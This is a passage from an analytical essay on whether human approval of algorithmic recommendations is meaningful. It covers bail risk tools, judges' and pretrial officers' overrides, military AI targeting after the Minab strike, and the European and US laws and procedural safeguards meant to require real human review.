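The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate the judges, predicting their release decisions using only the facts available to the original tool. The better judges outperformed their imitation, which suggests that the extra information helped them. The others did worse than theirs, so whatever else they were considering made their decisions less accurate.

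In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race. Court records partly fit these answers, as the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling and the others relied more on money bail. Wealth is a poor guide to risk, so money bail can free a dangerous defendant who can pay and jail a harmless one who can't.

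The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by as much as 12 points, according to the NBER summary. The better judges showed no such drop. A low-risk defendant could go to jail because of someone else's case, and the court's records would show an ordinary override.

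The evidence that some judges do better is stronger than the evidence about why. Judges may not know what influences them, and a judge who asks about mental health may also be more careful in other ways. Giving every judge the same questions to ask might therefore not make them equally skilled.

### The reasons judges give

Interviews suggest that many overrides begin with doubts about the scores' legitimacy. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts. Some thought the tools overstated risk by counting old convictions or unemployment, which can stand in for race and poverty. One judge described a 62-year-old charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack. His long criminal history gave him a high score, but she rejected the recommendation to restrict his release.

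The same judge thought the scores understated risk when they left out weapons, victims and juvenile records. Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. The client had been carrying a high-capacity magazine, and the judge ordered him detained.

Both overrides seem carefully reasoned, but a good reason to doubt a score is not evidence that the judge's forecast is better. Old convictions may deserve less weight than the tool gives them, or the judge may be underrating them. With the magazine, a judge might sensibly worry about a small chance of a shooting, because a score for the chance of a new arrest doesn't measure how bad the crime would be. That judge would be disagreeing about which risks are acceptable rather than correcting the forecast.

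Other judges described using the score when it was convenient. One said he normally looked into why a score was high to see whether he agreed with the recommendation, but turned straight to the number when he had to rush into court unprepared. The same judge may therefore review one recommendation properly and approve the next without review. Another judge admitted citing the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. Judges often opened hearings by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, then introduced departures with "despite the risk score".

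Esthappan argues that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Judges feared releasing someone who would then hurt a person, while treating a low-scoring defendant harshly did them no political harm. The interviews cannot measure how common each practice was, but the departures in New York went in the direction this pressure would push judges.

Judges may also follow recommendations they doubt. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16 percent of the judges usually decided as the tool recommended but did not usually agree with its scores. Some may have reached the same decision for their own reasons, but others were probably deferring to the tool.

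### Changes before the judge sees the file

Pretrial officers, who prepare the risk reports, can also change a recommendation. For *Overriding (In)justice*, which focuses on Virginia, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, most of them pretrial staff. Officers in Virginia may formally override the bail tool if they explain why in writing, but the state asks them to do so in no more than 15 percent of cases. Some get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding a note about aggravating circumstances.

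Officers can also influence the score, because some of its factors require interpretation. One factor in Virginia's tool is whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted any work that took up 20 hours a week, whether or not the person paid tax on it. A colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer said that when a defendant was close to the cut-off, he changed the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. He sometimes kept the more favourable version if he thought it was legitimate.

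The officers' motives resemble the judges'. One officer recommended jail for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released, although the tool does not forecast overdoses. Another never recommended release for people charged with rape. He wanted the judge, not his office, to be responsible if such a person went free and attacked someone, and said he would rather override the computer and "let the judge override me".

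This arrangement can fail even if everyone involved has doubts. When the tool recommends release, an officer may still recommend detention, expecting the judge to correct it if necessary, and the judge may follow that recommendation because she assumes the officer had a good reason. The defendant then goes to jail even though neither of them has decided that jail is right.

Some defendants never get a score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial staff suspected that guards sometimes said a defendant had refused so they wouldn't have to arrange one. A public defender told Riley that a note about a missing interview could count against the client. A judge could read it as a lack of cooperation by the defendant, even if a guard had decided not to arrange the interview.

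These practices also make override rates hard to interpret. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always towards detention. If a judge adopted every recommendation the officers made, her decisions would differ from the algorithm's in about 80 of 1,000 cases. A researcher who had only the algorithm's output would count these as the judge's overrides, even though she had only followed the officers. If the officers had instead changed the answers used to calculate the score, the records would show the judge agreeing with the software every time, although a human had altered the outcome.

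### Power and skill

A judge who decides on overrides herself and rejects half of the recommendations to detain clearly has the power to refuse. But if her overrides are no better than random, she is like the random reviewer described earlier, and her approvals can be nominal no matter how often she refuses.

That may be too harsh on some of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The study measured the combined effect of each judge's choices. A judge might reliably notice when a report lists someone else's convictions, but undo the benefit by jailing harmless people after a frightening case. Her approvals would be a real check on clerical errors, even though defendants would be worse off overall than if she had followed the tool.

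An override therefore proves that the human has power over the outcome, but it doesn't prove that the human uses that power well. If a court cites frequent overrides as evidence that judges make the decisions rather than software, it may well be right. Defendants whom judges jailed against the tool's advice would still need to know whether the judges had seen something the tool missed.

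## Whether a reserved decision means much when the human only ratifies

There are at least three reasons to reserve bail, sentencing and strike decisions for humans. A human can judge the particular case, answer for the result, and show respect for the person affected by thinking about their case. Someone who ratifies a proposal approves it without judging its merits, and so seems to do none of these things. If these were the only reasons to reserve the decision, the rule would achieve nothing when the human only ratified, because the human would sign whatever the software proposed.

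Humans may also have other roles in an automated system. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on why regulators add people to such systems, lists several, including resilience, which means keeping things going, or stopping them, when the system fails. A commander who has approved every target list since January can still refuse the next one after a bad strike, without waiting for a new law or new software. That power has value even when unused, but it can weaken. If the analysts who knew how to check a target by hand have left, the commander can still stop the strikes but can't quickly replace the analysts' judgment.

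### Judgment of the particular case

Green argues that people can't supply the judgment that oversight rules expect of them. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 passed or proposed laws. The least demanding restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so having a person rubber-stamp the decision can be enough to avoid the restriction. Others rely on the human's discretion to override the algorithm, or ask for "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the algorithm and weighs other information.

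Green finds little evidence that people can do any of this reliably. Explaining an algorithm's output hasn't helped people use its predictions better, and sometimes makes them trust wrong predictions more. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, so those same staff are badly suited to the job of checking its predictions.

That mismatch matters less than it might seem, because a reviewer can catch clerical errors without forecasting better than the tool.

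Green's more serious charge is that ineffective oversight makes flawed tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk tool called COMPAS at sentencing. It required warnings to accompany the scores and ruled that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because scores that never change a sentence can't improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use them.

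A score's influence can fall between informing a sentence and determining it. If a judge was undecided after weighing everything else, the score could change the sentence without being the main reason for it. But the court's safeguard is also weak because it depends on judges knowing what they would have done without the score, and people often don't notice that a score has influenced them. The warnings may not help much either. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača that tested the Wisconsin remedy and found only limited effects.

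One reply to Green is that even a weak check can stop gross errors. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who missed out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Software can also fail in ways that a person would spot at once. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo on the road at night, which a human driver would steer around even without having seen one before.

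The reply is right about errors like these, but it doesn't justify ratification, because the person who looked into Taylor's file was judging it. A reviewer who only glances at each file can stop errors that look absurd, so the value of the glance depends on how many of the tool's errors do. At Minab, the target's entry described part of a naval base, and nothing on its face looked wrong.

A weak check can do harm if it persuades an agency to use the software more widely. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and a hurried reviewer catches one in ten of its errors and never rejects a correct recommendation. If having the reviewer leads the agency to use the software for 1,000 cases instead of 200, the agency makes 90 errors instead of the 20 it would have made without the reviewer.

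Whether that is worse depends on what would have happened in the other 800 cases. In court, judges would have had to decide them anyway. If judges working alone were wrong 15 percent of the time, they would have made 120 errors in those cases, for a total of 140, so using the tool more widely would be an improvement. In war, many of the other 800 strikes might never have happened, because nobody would have proposed the targets. Green wrote about government agencies, but the criticism that weak oversight legitimises flawed tools is more worrying for targeting than for bail.

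### Who answers for the decision

An officer who only ratifies a strike has still signed for it, so investigators have someone to question. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported for Cronkite News in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Bo (2025) disputes the idea that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, must always leave gaps in accountability.

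If this view is right, it may not matter much how an officer reached a decision. An officer who signs a file without reading it is still responsible for the decision, and knowing this gives officers a reason to read the next file.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had the opposite worry, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

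Green, citing Elish, describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. Representatives of the three companies that produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

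The detective doesn't fit Elish's idea perfectly, because anyone who knew that 24 matches in 25 were wrong had a strong reason to look for other evidence, and a detective normally has the power to do so. An officer with twenty seconds and a file written by the software fits it much better. Organisations can also benefit from the human's presence before anything goes wrong. Green notes that Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected.

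Naming an approver is therefore not enough to hold the right person accountable. Legal fault often depends on what someone knew or should have known, as in the dereliction charge that Just Security considered after Minab. An officer has a good defence if the file gave no hint of the mistake and there was no other source to check. A court that rejects this defence holds the wrong person accountable, but if it accepts the defence, nobody is held accountable unless investigators turn to the people who designed the process. The commanders at Minab who reportedly bypassed warnings would have a weaker defence, but none of them has yet had to answer publicly for their approval.

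Lushenko, who surveyed officers about their trust in AI, thinks the military needs guidelines on who is accountable when someone misuses tools like Maven, according to a June 2026 article in Small Wars Journal. A signature would not settle who is accountable if ten people had handled the file first.

American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings, so they answer for them mainly by giving reasons that a higher court can review and, in many states, by facing voters. Crootof and colleagues count the ability to give reasons when questioned as a human strength, but note a debate over how many of those reasons are rationalisations after the fact. A judge who ratified a recommendation to detain can cite only the score, and any other reason she gave would be one she thought of later.

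### What the affected person is owed

Someone facing jail might want a human to make the decision even if a machine would be more accurate. Solove and Matsumi (2024) give a reason to take this preference seriously, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. Automated decisions also rely heavily on what can be counted, which they think changes the nature of the decision. If so, a defendant is owed someone who considers what the score leaves out, and a judge who only ratifies the score hasn't done that.

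Huq doubts that people have any general right to a human decision. He tests four possible grounds for one and finds none sufficient: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the complaint that machines don't reason or treat people as individuals, and harmful effects on society. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, with protections for due process, privacy and equality.

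Insisting on human decisions can hurt the people it is meant to respect. Huq's example is Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human decisions in 2018 and was far less successful at finding bad pipes. Human judgment can also be arbitrary. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile court judges who gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq in The Regulatory Review, suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may in time call for decisions by AI.

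If Huq is right, a defendant loses nothing when a judge ratifies the output of a good tool, provided that the defendant can challenge it. But his argument covers only part of this subject, because he would not use machines for decisions that involve morally charged judgments. A bail forecast may not involve any. A sentence usually depends on what the offender deserves as well as on risk, and a strike can require someone to weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage. Green takes a similar position. He grants that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but holds that justice for individuals requires human judgment where ethics and context matter.

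Crootof and colleagues would ask what role the human is meant to play, such as correcting errors or protecting the dignity of the person affected. They warn against the "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at, machines are better at"), in which regulators list the strengths of each and assume that a combination will have them all. The combination may instead pair slow, biased humans with software too fast and rigid for them to correct.

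A judge could do well at one role and badly at the other. Suppose she lets a defendant speak, listens, explains the order in plain words, and then adopts the recommendation as she always does. The defendant has received some of the respect a hearing is meant to provide, even though the judge only ratified the recommendation. But if nothing the defendant said could have changed the result, her courtesy was also misleading, as the motor vehicle clerk's was.

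### Control through earlier choices

Some people accept that the final approval may be empty but deny that this matters, because humans have already made the important choices. A July 2026 essay in Small Wars Journal describes a commander who sets the geographic boundaries, rules of engagement, target characteristics, confidence thresholds and abort procedures before a mission. The writer asks whether that is meaningful human judgment, or whether someone else must repeat it by clicking "approve" in the final second. That person may have been awake for 18 hours, under fire and without time for an independent review. The writer concedes that the click may reassure the public but thinks it can become a ritual.

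Huq's analysis gives this some support. He thinks the dispute over a right to a human decision is about when humans take part rather than whether they do, because humans design and implement machine-learning tools.

The earlier choices amount to control only if the people who make them know roughly how often the system is wrong. A commander who sets the cut-off at 80 because that yields enough targets has decided only how many people to attack. To decide what error rate to accept, the commander would also need to know, for example, that about one target in twenty above that score is a mistake. Loosening the criteria to get more names, as Unit 8200 reportedly did with Lavender, is a human choice, but anyone who makes it without an error rate can't tell how many people will be wrongly targeted.

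They also need to have foreseen the kind of case that comes up, which commanders at Minab apparently had not. Software's reliability can also change from place to place. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns, in a paper on AI in warfare, that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can produce confident but wrong outputs in another. A model trained on overhead images of Houston, for instance, would not do well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. The same threshold may therefore be sensible in one campaign and reckless in the next.

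The same paper holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. That is a good reason to care about earlier choices, but also to doubt that a commander who inherits a finished system has much control over it.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion held about three months into the war, Jack Shanahan explained that the Pentagon requires two senior reviews of an autonomous weapon that selects its own targets, one before design and one before fielding. A decision support system whose users approve everything could have much the same effect on the battlefield. On Shanahan's description, though, it would not need those reviews, because a person formally selects the target. In that case, the approval is worse than meaningless, because it exempts the system from reviews it would have faced if everyone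 had admitted that the machine was choosing.

In court, toolmakers, legislatures and counties make most of the choices that precede the judge's decision. Their rules can be public and democratic, and may treat people more evenly than individual judges do. But the rules can't take account of a fact about one defendant that nobody thought to include, and hearings before a judge exist partly to consider such facts. If a legislature thinks its rule is good enough without a judge's assessment, it could make release automatic for low scores and take responsibility for the results, which would be more honest than sending each defendant to a judge who always agrees.

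### The Pentagon's position and the September hearing

The Trump administration says humans remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions", according to KTVZ. President Trump told *Time* in April that he wouldn't allow AI to make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a letter to Congress, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the phrase is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

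On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

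Two of the organisations had set out their demands in June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other things, states ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated" and that the speed and scale of operations stay within what users can mentally handle. The hearing record also includes Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), whose signatories want companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain altogether. They believe this use of AI creates significant new risks for accountability.

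Another witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, had earlier estimated, on the panel with Shanahan, that 1,000 strikes in a day would leave about seventy seconds for each decision if someone made them one after another. This is a rough calculation (a full day divided by 1,000 is 86 seconds) and does not measure how long anyone's review took. Several officers can work at once, and planners may have examined the first day's targets months before. Feldstein also put the total at more than 13,000 strikes in about 38 days, which by the same method would allow about four minutes for each.

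Shanahan's account of how approval works is more useful than the arithmetic. He said a three-star commander relies on a team of professionals to explain why they are hitting a target, so the conversation may be very brief unless the target is especially sensitive. He assumed the Minab site was approved quickly because it was already on the standing list. A brief conversation is reasonable only if the team has already checked the target. Shanahan is confident that a person should check every target, but he worries that pressure to find more targets will lead to rubber-stamping.

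The Pentagon and its critics can therefore both be right, since Hegseth's statement is only about who makes the decision. The Pentagon could answer its critics better by giving figures on how many approved targets turn out to be wrong than by offering another assurance about who has final authority.

### Ratifying an accurate tool

If a tool is accurate and the human is not, ratifying its output may produce better results than reviewing it carefully. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done worse when they overrode the tool. A judge who thought hard about a case but made the forecast less accurate would serve the defendant poorly.

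Whether reviewing beats ratifying depends on the tool's error rate e, and on the reviewer's detection rate d and false rejection rate f. It also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let A be the harm of approving a wrong recommendation and R the harm of rejecting a right one. Reviewing does less harm than approving everything if

e × d × A > (1 − e) × f × R.

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents by catching errors, and the right side is the harm of rejecting good recommendations. The table shows how high the tool's error rate must be before reviewing is worthwhile, for three invented reviewers:

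| Reviewer | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Break-even error rate if both mistakes are equally bad | Break-even error rate if a wrong approval is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 50% | 2% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Stops only glaring errors | 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Barely better than random | 10% | 8% | 44% | 7.4% |

The last reviewer should ratify unless the tool is terrible or wrong approvals are especially harmful, so the objection is correct about some reviewers. But a reviewer who stops only glaring errors does better than one who ratifies everything, even when the tool is wrong only 2 percent of the time. Someone who trusts a good tool should therefore usually defer to it but stay ready to stop an obvious mistake, which takes more attention than signing everything.

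All of this requires knowing at least a rough error rate. Feldstein said he didn't know the rate for targeting in Iran, and that the information was either classified or had never been gathered. Shanahan agreed that the military must compare how well humans, machines and the two together perform. He thinks people sometimes hold machines to a higher standard than humans, and that only data can show whether this is justified. Without that data, anyone who claims that officers should trust the tool is guessing how often it is wrong and which row of the table applies.

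An average error rate can also mislead a reviewer. Suppose a targeting system is wrong on 2 percent of targets overall, but on 20 percent of those whose records are more than ten years old. If wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad, the reviewer should ratify a typical target but examine one with old records. A reviewer who knew only the overall error rate would ratify both.

People affected by a decision can help reveal such errors if they can contest it, but Huq is wary of relying on individual appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* sets out his view that people have a claim to a well-calibrated instrument, not to a correct decision every time. He imagines wealthy parents who appeal low grades their children deserved and win because the human reviewers make mistakes. These appeals would raise the overall error rate, so he wants reviews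 to also examine how the tool performs across many cases.

That is sensible for grades, but even a review of many cases needs a way to find the errors. Catherine Taylor knew she had been turned down, and a defendant's lawyer can point out a conviction that belongs to someone else. But a man on a target list doesn't know there is a file, so he can't explain that he bought his phone from a fighter, and nobody can explain the decision to him beforehand. After the strike he may be dead, and the army may count him as a militant.

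Undiscovered errors make the tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets, but only 20 of the mistakes are discovered. Its measured error rate is 2 percent. If approving a wrong strike and rejecting a right one count as equally bad, a discerning reviewer does more good than harm only when the error rate is above 3.8 percent. An army that trusted the measured rate would therefore tell its officers to ratify, although a discerning reviewer would have stopped 50 wrong strikes while rejecting 18 right ones.

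## Rules and procedures that ask for more than a signature

If a signature were enough to make a decision human, an organisation could comply with any rule against automated decisions by paying someone to sign. European lawmakers and judges have therefore tried to define real human involvement, and members of the US Congress proposed their own rules in 2026, after AI helped to pick targets in Iran. Most of these rules concern the reviewer's position, such as whether the reviewer has the authority to refuse, and don't require anyone to check how many mistakes the reviewer catches.

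### Legal tests in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In guidelines from 2017, revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations that they can't escape the restriction by inventing a human role. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

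These guidelines cover authority, competence and information, but not time or the penalties for refusing. The GDPR also does not cover police and criminal courts, which fall under a parallel EU directive that restricts solely automated decisions in a similar way.

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. Under that view, the applicant could not have gotten an explanation from anyone, since the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

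This is close to a legal test for ratification, because it depends on how much the score affects the outcome, but that effect can be hard to prove. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. In a case with weaker evidence, a lawyer might point to a high match rate between scores and decisions. That may not show influence, since Dane County's commissioners usually matched the tool even without seeing its recommendation. The best evidence that someone draws strongly on a score would be a comparison of their decisions with and without it.

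The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. These provisions have been in force since February 2026, with a parallel version for the police.

The same Act made full automation easier. Organisations may now take many kinds of significant decision by software alone, provided that people can learn about the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. Organisations therefore have less reason to use a nominal human approver, because they lose less by automating openly. A person who proves that the human involvement was meaningless will now often win only a right to these safeguards, not a ban on the practice.

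Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. A supplier could meet much of this with a good manual and a working stop button, even if reviewers then approved everything. Reviewers who are aware of automation bias may still not resist it. The Act also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

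The high-risk category includes certain tools that help judges apply the law to facts, although a simple points table like the PSA probably would not count as AI under the Act. The requirements for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, so as of December 2026 no European court has to comply with Article 14. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover systems like Lavender or Maven.

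### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* would apply to any use of force by the US military that involves an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. The Secretary of Defense would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each such use. Intentionally lethal uses would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Any one of the three would be enough, so a nominal approval would satisfy this part of the bill.

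Another part of the bill is more demanding. For five years after the bill became law, a commander or operator would have to verify each target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This wording is looser than the check against a non-AI source that Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes. If an analyst based a report mostly on Maven's output and added a paragraph, the report would not be exclusively generated by AI.

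The source also does not have to be recent. People, not AI, had given the school in Minab its outdated military label. An officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry could have claimed to meet the requirement, and the entry would have confirmed the mistake. A better rule would require evidence that the software had not used, and would set a maximum age for that evidence.

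The bill exempts missile defence, where there may be only seconds to respond. It would require a report within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. Congress would learn about some of the drawbacks of verification from this report, but not how many wrong targets verification had caught or missed.

Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 16 July 2026 with three colleagues, one of them a Republican. It went to the Armed Services Committee. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), one of the sponsors, a supporter from Win Without War warned about the consequences when systems fail through "bad data or rubber-stamp approvals". The bill was still a proposal in early December. Axios thought Congress was most likely to adopt any such limits through the annual defence bill.

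### The House and Senate defence bills

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons does not require senior reviews of decision support systems. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would narrow this gap. Section 1513 of the May 2026 subcommittee text would give the Pentagon a year to extend its policies to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including target development. The policies would have to set requirements for approval, testing, training, operator intervention and audits.

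Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system has weighed the same factors. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight in the same article but thought it would be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved.

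The provision would let the Pentagon decide nearly all of the rules' content, including what counts as an adequate check on a recommended target. The Pentagon could also continue every current operation while it wrote the rules.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more specific. It would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee also wants a study of whether using AI erodes essential military skills. But the text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the office that would have to test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

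Two other proposals would make it easier to examine approvals afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced in June, would require detailed records of how the military selected targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Representative Yassamin Ansari's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require a report to Congress on the AI used in the strikes on Iran, including its false positives and whether it ever selected targets without confirmation by a person. The figures on false positives would be more useful than the answer about confirmation, because the Pentagon could truthfully say that a person confirmed every target even if officers had approved everything the AI proposed.

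The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill. By mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a joint text, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). A month later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared two separate versions, and there was no sign by early December that Congress had enacted either. President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite its directive, so it may do so anyway, but without a law it can decide whether the new version covers target recommendations.

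### An independent source

A command or a court could adopt several further safeguards without waiting for a law. One is to give the reviewer evidence that did not come from the software. Since Minab, Central Command has made more use of open-source intelligence. The drone and West Point experiments also suggest that people make fewer mistakes by following a machine when they can check the evidence, although the two experiments differed in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

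Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm despite having more information. An independent source is most useful when it directly helps detect a particular kind of mistake. For example, a recent photograph can show whether a barracks is now a school.

The main drawback of requiring a second source is the time and equipment needed to collect the evidence, since someone has to obtain a new image of each site and look at it. The requirement becomes a formality when the second source is a copy of the first. Two databases may both list a building as military because one imported its entries from the other, and an officer who sees the same label twice may feel more confident in it. Recording where each piece of evidence came from, and when, would expose some of these cases.

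### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who records an opinion before seeing the software's answer can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking people to choose which ingredients to replace in meals with the help of an AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately received a suggestion and an explanation. They still followed some, and they liked these designs less.

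People may abandon an opinion even after recording it, as the drone experiment showed. But an auditor could at least use the record to see how often a reviewer had changed their mind and whether the changes were for the better.

This procedure gives up much of the time the software was supposed to save, because the reviewer has to work through the raw file before receiving any help. It is also difficult to follow honestly in targeting. If every file in the queue is a proposed strike, the analyst knows the recommendation before opening the first page and may soon start typing "valid" out of habit. A command could mix in sites that nobody has proposed as targets, so that the analyst has to work out which ones are military. This would add to the workload but make the opinions more informative.

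Judges have a similar problem if the clerk's printout of the score is on top of the case file. A court could withhold the printout until the judge had heard both lawyers and noted a provisional decision. In Dane County, however, the lawyers also received the printout, so the judge might have heard the score from them before noting that decision.

### Written reasons

Having to explain a decision can make people more careful. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit. It therefore matters what an organisation asks its reviewers to explain. A commander who has to account for the number of targets struck each day may become less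 careful about each target.

Many organisations ask for reasons only when someone departs from the software's recommendation, as Kentucky did, which makes approval the easier choice. Organisations that want to catch the software's mistakes should also make reviewers explain approvals, or at least a random sample of them.

Writing reasons takes a few minutes a case, which is a lot in a short bail hearing. The reasons usually decline into stock phrases, as when some Kentucky judges wrote only "flight risk". Language models could hide this decline, because a reviewer who hasn't read the file can now use one to produce a fluent paragraph about it in seconds. Requiring reviewers to cite a specific fact that the software did not supply would make reasons harder to fake, because an auditor could look the fact up.

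### Limits on caseload and speed

Overloaded reviewers miss more of a machine's failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulator. Participants often missed its failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but not when monitoring was their only task. This supports limiting a reviewer's total workload, including duties unrelated to reviewing, but a court or an army can't use it to determine how many cases are too many.

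Suppose a command limited each analyst to 16 files a day, or half an hour per file over eight hours. It would then need 63 analysts to clear a list of 1,000 targets in a day, or 13 to clear it in a week. Commanders would have to assign more staff, wait longer or strike fewer targets. They would be tempted to grant themselves exceptions at the start of a war, when the list is longest.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds could be enough to stop a weapon that has locked on to an ambulance in plain view, but it is too short to check an identity or the age of a database entry. The officer in Gaza who spent twenty seconds on a target took four times the proposed minimum, and so would have met the requirement.

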